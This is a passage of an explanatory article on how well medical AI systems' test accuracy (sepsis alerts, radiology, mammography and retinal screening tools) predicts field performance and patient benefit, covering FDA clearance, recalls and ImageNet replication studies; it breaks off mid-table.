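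Tuttle and colleagues applied both methods to the same 31,951 hospital stays. They calculated the per-patient figure from the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who never developed it, the highest score of the stay. They calculated the per-prediction figure by checking every hour whether recent scores had predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction. PPV fell from 14.5% to 4%, which raised the number of false alerts for each true one from six to 24.

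Other hospitals saw a smaller drop. In the four-system study, the per-prediction AUROC was 0.75 to 0.86 with a four-hour limit, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 with an eight-hour limit. Fine-tuning and differences in method may each explain some of the gap. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour since admission and averaged them, so their result doesn't reflect how well the model distinguished new arrivals from long-stay patients. Alerts were a burden even at the tuned sites. Wong and colleagues calculated that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

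Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to reduce this load, but muting can also hide correct alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC fell to 0.53. They suggest that in patients who later developed sepsis, early false alarms had suppressed the correct alerts that followed.

The time allowed between alert and illness can change the result as much as the unit of counting can. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied the first version of the model at two emergency departments in Houston. Its positive predictive value was 7.6% if sepsis had to follow within six hours of the alert and 31.4% if sepsis at any time in the stay counted. The second figure is generous because it includes alerts that came after sepsis had begun, which happened in half of the sepsis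 cases with an alert.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues scored one set of predictions, for 198,494 visits, against three common definitions. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (5,832 cases), 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition (3,881 cases) and 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals (2,366 cases). If the pass mark had been 0.87, the model would have failed under the CDC's definition and passed under the other two. Medicare's definition gave the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Sepsis-3, 6.8% compared with 11.4%, at the alert threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity.

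## Do medical imaging systems keep their accuracy at new sites?

Most imaging systems lose some accuracy on images from hospitals that did not supply their training data, and a minority lose a lot. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed studies from 2015 to early 2021 that had tested an algorithm on images from both its original source and outside sources. Of 86 algorithms, 70 did worse on the outside images. The breakdown in Ridley's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* works out to 21 algorithms that lost at least 0.10 in AUROC, 21 that lost between 0.05 and 0.10, 40 that changed by less than 0.05, and four that gained 0.05 or more. The outside test sets were usually small, so luck affected individual results. But luck alone would have produced about as many gains of 0.05 or more as losses of that size,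 and the losses outnumbered the gains by about ten to one.

Those algorithms are now old, and only three of the studies collected any data prospectively. More recently, *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (Alhasan, Azzam and colleagues, 2025) pooled 45 studies of software that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. The sensitivity of commercial systems was 0.077 lower in clinical use than in validation studies, and their specificity was 0.032 lower. Judging by the reported percentage losses, sensitivity fell from about 95% to 87%, so the systems missed about 13 bleeds in every 100 instead of 5. The loss was largest, at 0.134, for bleeds between the skull and the brain's outer membrane, which often need urgent surgery.

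These figures come from two sets of studies that did not follow the same products from validation into use, so some of the gap may come from differences in patients or scanners. The spread among studies of a single product is at least as important to a buyer. Alhasan and colleagues list three studies of Aidoc software, with sensitivities of 89%, 87% and 68%. They advise hospitals to expect sensitivity 7% to 8% below the vendor's figure, but a hospital that got the third result would have seen a much larger shortfall.

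### A model that recognised the hospital

An imaging model can get a high test score by working out where an image came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. They then tested it on new images from both, and on images from a third hospital network, in Indiana:

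| Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The model did no better at either of its home hospitals taken separately than at the new site, so the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 does not show a loss of skill. The combined score for the home hospitals was high because 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia and only 1% of NIH's did. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, using no information about the lungs, had an AUROC of 0.861. A network can easily learn to tell the hospitals apart. One that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. Metal markers that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray helped, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

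Learning to recognize the hospital also seems to have made the model worse at finding pneumonia. The researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, varying only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUROC was 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUROC was 0.899 on images from those hospitals and 0.641 on images from Indiana. The drop in Indiana is uncertain because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, but the misleading rise at the training hospitals is clear.

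Scoring each hospital separately would have exposed the problem without any outside data, but it would not catch every case. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency-department X-rays from ward X-rays with 100% accuracy because the two departments used machines from different makers. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% compared with 33%), so a model trained only at Mount Sinai could have used the same shortcut.

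### One algorithm on three makes of machine

Equipment can also shift a system's scores, so that the same alert threshold has different effects on different machines. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial program, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The program scores each mammogram from 0 to 100 for suspicion of cancer. The median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE machines and 3 on Philips machines. Radiologists found cancer at least as often on the Philips machines as on the others, so healthier patients do not explain the low scores.

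The researchers first chose the single alert threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity across all the mammograms, which was 23. They then chose a threshold for each make in the same way:

| Machine | Cancers | Found by radiologists | Flagged at 23 | Specificity at 23 | Own threshold | Flagged at own threshold | Specificity at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
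| Siemens | 74 | 62 | 67 | 77% | 37 | 65 | 88% |
| GE | 21 | 20 | 19 | 78% | 30 | 19 | 83% |
| Philips | 35 | 33 | 23 | 95% | 16 | 27 | 92% |

At the shared threshold, the program missed twelve cancers on Philips machines, a third of the cancers imaged on them. With a separate threshold, it detected four of those twelve, but this raised sensitivity to only 77%, compared with 88% on Siemens machines and 94% for the radiologists who read the Philips images.

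The evidence against a shared threshold is stronger than the evidence that the program remains much worse on Philips machines after adjustment. The 77% is based on only 35 cancers, and its 95% confidence interval, 60% to 90%, overlaps with the Siemens result. The program also had its highest specificity on Philips images, so a lower threshold would have caught more cancers but raised more false alarms. Blum and colleagues set and scored the thresholds on the same mammograms, which probably makes all the adjusted figures look better than they should. They suspect that the program was trained on too few Philips images. An executive at its maker, iCAD, told them that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Differences in how the machines process images could have had the same effect. The program's licence covered all three makes, and neither the screening programme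 nor its radiologists had known that the scores differed.

If unfamiliar images are the cause, training on local images should help. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, tested this with models that detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. They trained one model at each of three American hospitals and tested it at the other two. The average AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.86 for models tested where they were trained. Further training on 5,000 images from the new hospital raised the average to 0.84, recovering most of the loss. The worst case, an NIH model tested in Boston, rose from 0.645 to 0.883.

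The retrained models' AUROC fell by an average of 0.176 at the hospitals they came from. The researchers used a standard retraining method without adjusting it, so better methods might avoid some of this loss. But a vendor that retrains for each customer ends up with many different models, and the original acceptance test is weak evidence of how any of them will perform. Of 416 AI devices with US clearance, Wu and colleagues found only six whose makers reported retraining them on new data.

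### IDx-DR: who gets a result

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. IDx-DR analyses photographs of the retina to determine whether a patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist. In 2018 it became the first AI system the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a doctor reading the image.

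The acceptance criterion for IDx-DR is unusually well documented. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites and set goals in advance of more than 85% sensitivity and more than 82.5% specificity. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could have been slightly below the goal. IDx-DR gave a result for 819 (96%) of the 852 patients with an expert reference diagnosis.

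*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) reports the use of IDx-DR on 1,716 patients at a specialist diabetes hospital in north-east Germany. Among patients who got a result, its sensitivity was 90.2%, slightly higher than in the trial. But a third of the patients got no result, because staff could not take a full set of photographs for 133 and the software rejected the photographs of another 438 as too poor. Including patients who got no result, IDx-DR identified only 52.7% of those with more than mild disease.

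The two sensitivities are linked by a simple formula:

sensitivity among all patients = sensitivity among patients with a result × share of diseased patients who get a result

In Germany, 183 of the 313 diseased patients (58%) got a result. The system detected disease in 90.2% of those 183, or 52.7% of all 313. A study that excludes ungradable patients reports only the 90.2%. More than mild disease was also more common among patients without a result (23%) than among those with one (16%).

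How much an ungradable image matters depends on what the clinic does next. The 52.7% treats every patient without a result as a missed case, but a sensible clinic would send those patients to a specialist. The raw counts from both studies allow a comparison:

| | Pivotal trial | German hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients without a result | 4% | 33% |
| Sensitivity among patients with a result | 87% | 90% |
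| Sensitivity if no result counts as a miss | 83% | 53% |
| Diseased patients referred, if no result means referral | 88% | 94% |
| All patients referred, if no result means referral | 32% | 52% |

With automatic referral, the German hospital would have missed only 18 of its 313 diseased patients. It would also have sent 900 of the 1,716 patients to a specialist, 571 of them only because the system had given no result. Poor images would then create extra work for specialists, and the system would eliminate about half of the eye examinations.

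### How far the protocol explains the German result

The German staff never used drops to widen patients' pupils. Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), who worked at the same hospital, explain in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* that screening should be possible without an eye specialist present, and that drops can be dangerous for some patients. In the trial, staff used drops if they could not get good photographs without them, and 23.6% of participants needed them to get a result. Without drops, about 27% of the trial's patients would have had no result. On that estimate, not using drops accounts for roughly three-quarters of the difference between the share of patients without a result in the trial (4%) and at the hospital (33%).

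Other differences in procedure and patients probably explain the rest. About a third of the trial's participants needed more than one attempt at the photographs, but the German staff could not retake images once the software had rejected them. The trial also excluded people with known retinal disease, while the German patients had had diabetes for an average of 17 years and some had already had laser treatment. Hunfeld and colleagues found that only 32% of patients with pupils under 3 mm wide got a result.

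Results also varied by operator. One nurse failed to get any image from 16% of patients and another from 3%. A medical student's share of unusable images fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth, then rose to 19% after a break of more than six months. The trial had given its operators standard training, so a clinic with high staff turnover could fall short of the trial's 96% even if it used drops.

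These results don't suggest that the software had become worse at recognising disease. If the German hospital had obtained results for as large a share of its diseased patients as the trial did, its sensitivity among all patients would have been about 86%. The acceptance criterion predicted sensitivity well among patients with gradable images, but its figure for gradability applied only to clinics that followed the trial's procedure.

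### The reference diagnosis and false alarms

As with sepsis, measured sensitivity depends on how experts decide who has the disease. In an earlier laboratory test, a nearly identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97%, ten percentage points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the reference diagnosis. In the laboratory test, experts judged the same photographs as the software, so disease not visible in them could not count as a miss. The trial's experts had three-dimensional images that covered more than twice as much of the retina.

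Results from Poland fit this explanation. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* (Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues, 2024) reports a sensitivity of 99.3%, measured against specialists' readings of the patients' screening photographs. In Germany, the reference was an examination through widened pupils. An ophthalmologist who read only the photographs found 78% of the disease in patients with readable images, so IDx-DR's 90% was a good result.

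Specificity held up less well, falling from 91% in the trial to 83% in Germany and 69% in Poland. The share of people without referable disease who got a false alarm therefore more than tripled between the trial and the Polish clinics. The Polish figure was the same whether Polish or Indian specialists supplied the reference diagnosis, so strict graders are an unlikely cause. Hunfeld and colleagues saw the same tendency in Germany, where the software overstated disease severity in 41% of patients with a result and understated it in 5%. The software gave each patient one of four grades in the European clinics but a yes-or-no answer in the trial, so a lower alert threshold in Europe is one possible explanation. The German hospital only just met the trial's specificity goal of 82.5%, and the Polish clinics missed it by more than 13 percentage points.

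### ARDA after 600,000 patients

Google's Automated Retinal Disease Assessment (ARDA), which does the same job as IDx-DR, is one of the few imaging systems to have been checked in a large study after release. By the time of the study, Aravind Eye Hospitals had used it to screen more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, drew random samples about once a quarter from 2019 to 2023, for a total of 4,537 patients from 45 sites. Three American ophthalmologists graded one photograph from each patient.

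For severe disease, ARDA had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of 96.4%. It graded the few severe cases it missed as moderate, which still led to a referral. These figures are not comparable with IDx-DR's 87%, because severe disease is easier to recognise. For sight-threatening disease, a similar category, IDx-DR identified 37 of 38 cases in its trial.

The fairest comparison is with ARDA's own earlier tests. For sight-threatening disease, which here includes swelling at the centre of the retina, its sensitivity after release was 95.9% and its specificity was 94.9%. In earlier studies in Thailand, its sensitivity was 90% to 95% and its specificity was 95% to 98%. Sensitivity showed no sign of falling after release, and specificity was at most slightly lower.

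The accuracy figures exclude the 20.9% of photographs that ARDA could not grade. Brant and colleagues also kept only images on which all three graders reached a consensus, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. The graders saw the same narrow-field photographs as the software, so both could have missed disease near the edge of the retina. Google employees took part in the study, although random sampling limited their ability to choose favourable cases.

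Patients whose photographs ARDA could not grade went to a specialist, as they would have under automatic referral in Germany. This protects them from a missed diagnosis but adds to the specialists' work. ARDA could not grade the photographs of 32.5% of people over 60 and 14.9% of younger people, so a clinic with older patients can expect more referrals even if ARDA is just as accurate there.

### What the systems that held up had in common

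ARDA most likely stayed accurate because the clinics' images resembled those used to develop it. Its developers had trained it on more than 130,000 images, including sets from three Indian hospitals, and had tested it in India with one of the cameras that the clinics later used. The mammography program had apparently been trained on few images from Philips machines, and the pneumonia model on none of Indiana's X-rays. The collapsed-lung study also supports this explanation, since retraining on local images improved performance.

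Clinics got results for more of their patients when they followed a procedure similar to the one used in the test. ARDA's sites took up to three photographs of each eye and used drops if all of them failed, much as the IDx-DR trial did. The German hospital left out that part of the procedure and got no result for a third of its patients, but accuracy on the remaining patients barely changed.

Rejecting poor images also protects a system's measured accuracy. Google set a strict limit on image quality for ARDA, and the software rejected at least 351 photographs that the ophthalmologists could grade. RetCAD, a competitor that Poschkamp and colleagues tested on the same German patients, gave a score for every patient with a photograph. At its maker's alert threshold, its sensitivity was 70%. The researchers raised this to 94% by lowering the threshold, but specificity fell from 94% to 69%, and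 they chose the new threshold using data from the same patients. Because the two systems handle poor images differently, comparing their sensitivities without also comparing the share of patients who got a result would be misleading.

These explanations rest on a handful of systems. Yu and colleagues looked for study features associated with a larger or smaller loss of accuracy across their 86 algorithms and found none. A hospital can check whether its cameras and procedures match those in a vendor's test, and a good match makes a similar result more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A trial run on the hospital's own patients would measure the loss directly if the results included every patient.

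## Does regulatory clearance predict safety and benefit to patients?

A hospital buying an AI device in the United States can consider its FDA authorisation as well as the vendor's own figures. Almost all such devices are cleared through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" in purpose and technology to one already on the market, called the predicate. The maker must do some testing, but the route doesn't require a clinical trial. If nobody knows whether the predicate makes patients healthier, equivalence to it can't show whether the new device does.

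The predicate may have reached the market by comparison with a still older device, so gaps in evidence can carry over from one product to the next. The rules allow a device that its maker has voluntarily recalled to serve as a predicate. Two stricter routes, De Novo for new kinds of device and premarket approval for the riskiest, require evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Few AI devices take either route. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the FDA's public files on all 903 AI devices listed by August 2024 and found that 877 had used the 510(k) route, 22 De Novo and two premarket approval.

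### The evidence on file

Of the 903 devices, 505 (55.9%) had a clinical performance study reported in their files. Another 218 had files with a statement that no study had been done, and the other 180 had files with no information either way. Only 53 of the studies could be identified as prospective, and 12 of those were randomised. Another 193 used existing records, and the design of the other 259 was not given. A buyer could find a sensitivity figure for only 183 devices.

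Those studies mostly measured accuracy. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for evidence of benefit among all devices authorised by December 5, 2025, and found registered trials for 34. The main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or a similar measure in 28 of the trials and workflow in three. Only three measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or the ability to function.

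The true number is probably higher than three. The researchers took trial numbers from the FDA's summary pages, which are unlikely to list a trial that began after clearance. Their separate literature search used terms such as mortality and readmission, so it could have missed a trial that counted cancers overlooked at screening. But even if they missed nine out of ten outcome trials, only about 2% of devices would have one.

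The other devices may still work. A program that sharpens a scan or measures a heart chamber may be useful even if nobody has run a trial of its effect on deaths, and makers may hold unpublished studies. Abulibdeh and colleagues also point out that the FDA has monitoring information that the public can't see. But buyers lack a way to tell which devices help. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, Cajas Ordóñez calls clearance "the beginning of due diligence, not the end" and suggests asking vendors for the trial's registration number, its main outcome and a list of who was excluded.

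### Do recalls show which devices are unsafe?

A recall, in which a maker corrects or withdraws a product, is one of the few public signs of a safety problem. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty of the devices (6.3%) accounted for 182 recall events, 109 of which involved errors of diagnosis or measurement.

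About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the figure for 510(k) devices in general. Some of that difference could arise because many AI devices were too new to have had a late recall. But the pattern is similar in an analysis that allows for each device's time on the market. An estimated 3.4% of devices have a first recall within one year and 8.2% within five, so about two-fifths of the first recalls within five years happen in the first year.

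The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Lee and colleagues adjusted this figure for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. They did not adjust for whether the device included hardware, which could matter a good deal. In Windecker and colleagues' data, makers had recalled 12% of devices with hardware and 2% of software-only devices. If devices with hardware also tend to lack clinical studies, recalls would be more common among devices without studies even if the studies prevented no recalls.

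In the same data, makers had recalled 7.5% of devices without a reported study and 2.6% of devices with one. By a rough estimate, hardware could explain that whole difference only if about nine in ten hardware devices lacked a reported study, compared with just over a quarter of software-only devices. An imbalance that large is possible but extreme, so hardware more likely explains part of the difference than all of it.

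Volume of use is harder to rule out as an explanation. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events and 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch early. It seems at least as likely that their products are in more hospitals, where more people can notice a fault, and that large companies have staff to report faults. The analysis took account of whether a company was public but not of how many units were in use. A new model of a widely sold scanner might be cleared without a clinical study and also attract more recalls simply because more hospitals use it.

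If missing clinical studies lead to recalls, the link should be strong for diagnostic errors and weak for physical hazards, because a clinical study might reveal wrong diagnoses but would rarely reveal an electrical fault. Lee and colleagues don't break the association down by type of fault, which would help test this. For now, a missing study is a reasonable warning sign for a buyer, but nobody knows how many recalls requiring studies would prevent.

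The absence of recalls is also weak evidence of safety. Users will report a program that crashes, but one that runs smoothly and misses a larger share of cancers than it did in testing may never be recalled.

### Computer-aided detection: approved, paid for and little help

Mammography provides the longest record of what happened to patients after an authorisation. Computer-aided detection software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to consider. The FDA approved it in 1998, through premarket approval rather than 510(k), after promising studies on selected sets of mammograms. Medicare raised its payment for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

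Early results from ordinary clinics were poor. At seven American facilities that adopted the software by 2002, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by a fifth, but the number of cancers found rose only from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. The period after adoption included only 156 cancers, too few to rule out a modest gain in sensitivity. A later analysis of 1.6 million mammograms, summarised by NEJM Clinician, again found no change in sensitivity, but specificity at the adopting facilities fell by only half a percentage point. The early figures probably overstated the software's harm.

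*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with computer-aided detection software and 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results. Among 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it, though Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup.

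The software could find cancers, but radiologists couldn't make much use of its marks. On the most optimistic estimate Lehman and colleagues consider, it would reveal one otherwise missed cancer per 1,000 women while placing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on their images. Radiologists had to dismiss nearly all the marks to avoid sending far too many women for further tests. Some radiologists may also have relied on the software wrongly, since in an earlier experiment they were more likely to pass over a visible lesion if the software hadn't marked it.

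These comparisons were observational and tested the software as an addition to American practice. A randomised trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, compared one reader using the software with two readers without it, and concluded that the first arrangement could be an alternative to the second. The software may therefore save a second radiologist's time even if it adds little to the first one's accuracy.

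### What newer systems have delivered

European screening programmes often have two people read every mammogram, and recent studies have tested whether AI can improve on that or reduce the work.

- MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and to point out suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report its final results.
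- PRAIM followed ordinary screening at 12 German sites. Its software labelled clearly normal mammograms and warned radiologists who had passed over a highly suspicious one, as Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe.
- Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replaced the second reader with a Google system. They used past mammograms from two London centres, so no woman's care depended on the result.

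The Swedish detection rates below come from a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, which also reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work.

| | MASAI | PRAIM | London study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 105,934 | 461,818 | 45,602 |
| Who got AI | Chosen at random | Radiologists decided | Same women read both ways |
| Cancers found per 1,000 with AI | 6.4 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
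| Cancers found per 1,000 without AI | 5.0 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| False alarms | Specificity 98.5% both ways | 3.7% called back with AI, 3.8% without | Specificity 96.8% with AI, 96.5% without |

MASAI is the strongest of the three because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are detected between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's criterion of ruling out an increase of more than 20%, but it does not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

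Those numbers also show how sensitivity can overstate the benefit of a screening test. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the best estimate is that it prevented only 0.2 interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening or never have caused symptoms. Even if interval cancers had been equally common in both groups, the extra detections alone would have raised sensitivity to about 78%. Finding a cancer one screening round earlier may well help a woman, and the position paper treats the high share of small, invasive cancers among the extra detections as a sign of real benefit. The trial's results so far can't show how often earlier detection helps.

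PRAIM's gain in cancer detection depends on a statistical correction. Some radiologists used the AI viewer for mammograms already labelled normal and switched to their old software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving most weight to readers and cases for which either viewer was likely to be used, and several alternative methods gave similar results. Before correction, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, and more women were called back with AI (4.5% compared with 3.8%). Some gain is also supported by a direct count of 204 cancers (0.8 per 1,000 women) that radiologists in the AI group found after accepting a warning about a mammogram they had first judged unsuspicious, although a second reader might have caught some of these anyway.

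In PRAIM, 0.6 per 1,000 of the increase in detected cancers was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that doesn't always become dangerous. The remaining 0.4 per 1,000 was invasive cancer, and that increase could have been due to chance.

In London, AI cut the number of initial readings by 46%, after allowing for women whose images the system couldn't handle, and accuracy was no worse. It didn't lead to earlier diagnosis, however, because specialists dismissed most of the flagged cancers, much as happened with computer-aided detection. A pair of specialists made the final decision when readers disagreed, and at one centre whenever any reader recommended calling a woman back. Among 371 women whose cancers were found only after the original screening, the first reader or the AI flagged 124, compared with 51 flagged by two human readers. The specialists upheld 31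 of the 124 and 21 of the 51.

The specialists had some reason to overrule the system. It had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cancers where they overruled it and the location was known, and the great majority of the cases they reviewed were not cancer. They also rejected about three-quarters of the system's false alarms.

### When can accuracy stand in for benefit?

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters to patients, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Abulibdeh and colleagues classify sensitivity, specificity and AUROC as surrogate endpoints. A surrogate is valid only if improving it improves the outcome, and a correlation between the two among patients isn't enough to show that. For example, women whose cancers are found at screening live longer than women whose cancers are missed, but this is partly because slow-growing cancers are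 easier to catch.

Researchers usually validate a surrogate such as accuracy by collecting randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the patient outcome, then comparing each trial's effect on one with its effect on the other. If trials with larger gains in accuracy reliably show larger gains in the outcome, researchers can predict a new product's benefit from its accuracy, with a margin of error that reflects the scatter among trials. The prediction applies only to similar products used in a similar way.

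AI mammography has nowhere near this much evidence. MASAI provides one comparison, in which sensitivity rose by 6.7 percentage points and the change in interval cancers was somewhere between a 35% fall and an 18% rise. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of work published up to 2025, notes that no trial had yet reported mortality results. Most other kinds of AI device have no outcome trials to compare.

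Without that evidence, the case for relying on accuracy depends on how many steps lie between the software's output and the patient's recovery. IDx-DR, the eye-screening system, refers patients without a doctor reading the images, and treatment for diabetic eye disease is known to prevent blindness. Its sensitivity is therefore a fairly good guide to benefit, if patients get a result and keep their appointments. A program that advises a radiologist can help the patient only by changing the radiologist's decision, so an acceptance criterion should measure the two working together. In a companion British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the Google system working alone had a sensitivity 10 percentage points higher than the first human reader's. In London, where it worked with a human reader and specialists made the final decision,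 the gain over two human readers was 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

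## Does accuracy on a test set predict accuracy on different data?

Computer-vision researchers can study the gap between test and field performance more thoroughly than hospitals can, because they can run hundreds of models on the same two sets of images. When the models vary widely in quality, those that do better on the test usually also do better on new data, though their accuracy is often much lower there than on the test. But test scores are a poor guide to which of two models will do better on new data if the scores are nearly equal.

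The best-known experiment used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories on which researchers had compared image-recognition models for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set of 10,000 photographs by the original recipe. They took candidates from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to confirm what each one showed. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model on the old test dropped from 83% to 72%, so with a pass mark of 75% it would have passed the old test and failed the new one. The ranking hardly changed, however, and a simple formula came close to each model's new score:

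new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The drop in accuracy does not appear to come from overfitting, although researchers had spent years tuning models against the old test. Overfitting should have made the latest models gain the least on the new images, because they had benefited from the most tuning, but each point gained on the old test came with 1.11 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which their comparison would not reveal. Chance could not explain the drop, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point.

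They suspected instead that the new photographs were slightly harder. They knew what share of the workers had agreed that each photograph showed the named object. On a test set built from the photographs with the most agreement, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test. On a set matched to the original test's level of agreement, it was 12 points lower than on the original. All the photographs in both new sets had correct labels.

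The matching was flawed. Only about ten workers had judged each photograph, so the measured agreement was noisy, and the pool of candidates contained many unclear pictures. A candidate with high measured agreement was therefore often an unclear picture that had scored well by luck, like the test scores described earlier. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, asked 40 workers about each photograph and found average agreement of 85% for the old test and 81% for the new one. Correcting for this left only 3.6 (± 1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained. Most of the drop therefore came from a difference in difficulty that a careful team had tried to prevent and had not noticed.

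### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) checked whether such regular patterns also appear when the data differ more. They trained a varied set of models on one dataset, tested each on new cases from that dataset and on cases from a different source, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. They repeated this for many pairs of datasets, with more than 3,000 models in all. In many plots, the models lay almost exactly on a straight line.

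The relationship between accuracy on the original test set and accuracy on different data is closest to a straight line after a probit transform. The probit of an accuracy is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where one percentage point can be a large share of the remaining errors. A line on this scale explained 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet test, and 98.4% among 162 models on satellite photographs taken at least three years after the training images.

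Recht and colleagues had already shown how such a line could arise, in a model they offered as an illustration and not as the true explanation. Suppose every image has a difficulty, and difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Each model has a skill s, and its chance of getting an image right is the share of a standard bell curve below s minus the image's difficulty. This is the same as saying that the model succeeds when difficulty plus some random noise with variance 1 is less than s. Difficulty plus noise follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ² + 1, so

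probit(accuracy) = (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)

A second test set has a different μ and σ, but the probit of accuracy on it is still a linear function of s. Each model has the same s on both tests, so plotting the models' probits on the second test against their probits on the first also gives a straight line. If the new images are harder but equally varied, the line has a slope of 1 and lies below the line of equal accuracy. The argument assumes that a single number, s, describes how good a model is on both tests, and most of the exceptions below are cases in which one number is not enough.

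### From a test score to a forecast

A developer with field results for earlier models can use the line to forecast a new one's accuracy. Suppose a company sells software that sorts waste on a conveyor belt by material. It has labelled samples from customers' plants for three earlier versions, which, to keep the arithmetic simple, lie exactly on a line:

| Version | Test accuracy | Probit | Accuracy in plants | Probit |
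|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.84 | 68.2% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 85% | 1.04 | 73.5% | 0.63 |
| 3 | 90% | 1.28 | 79.5% | 0.82 |
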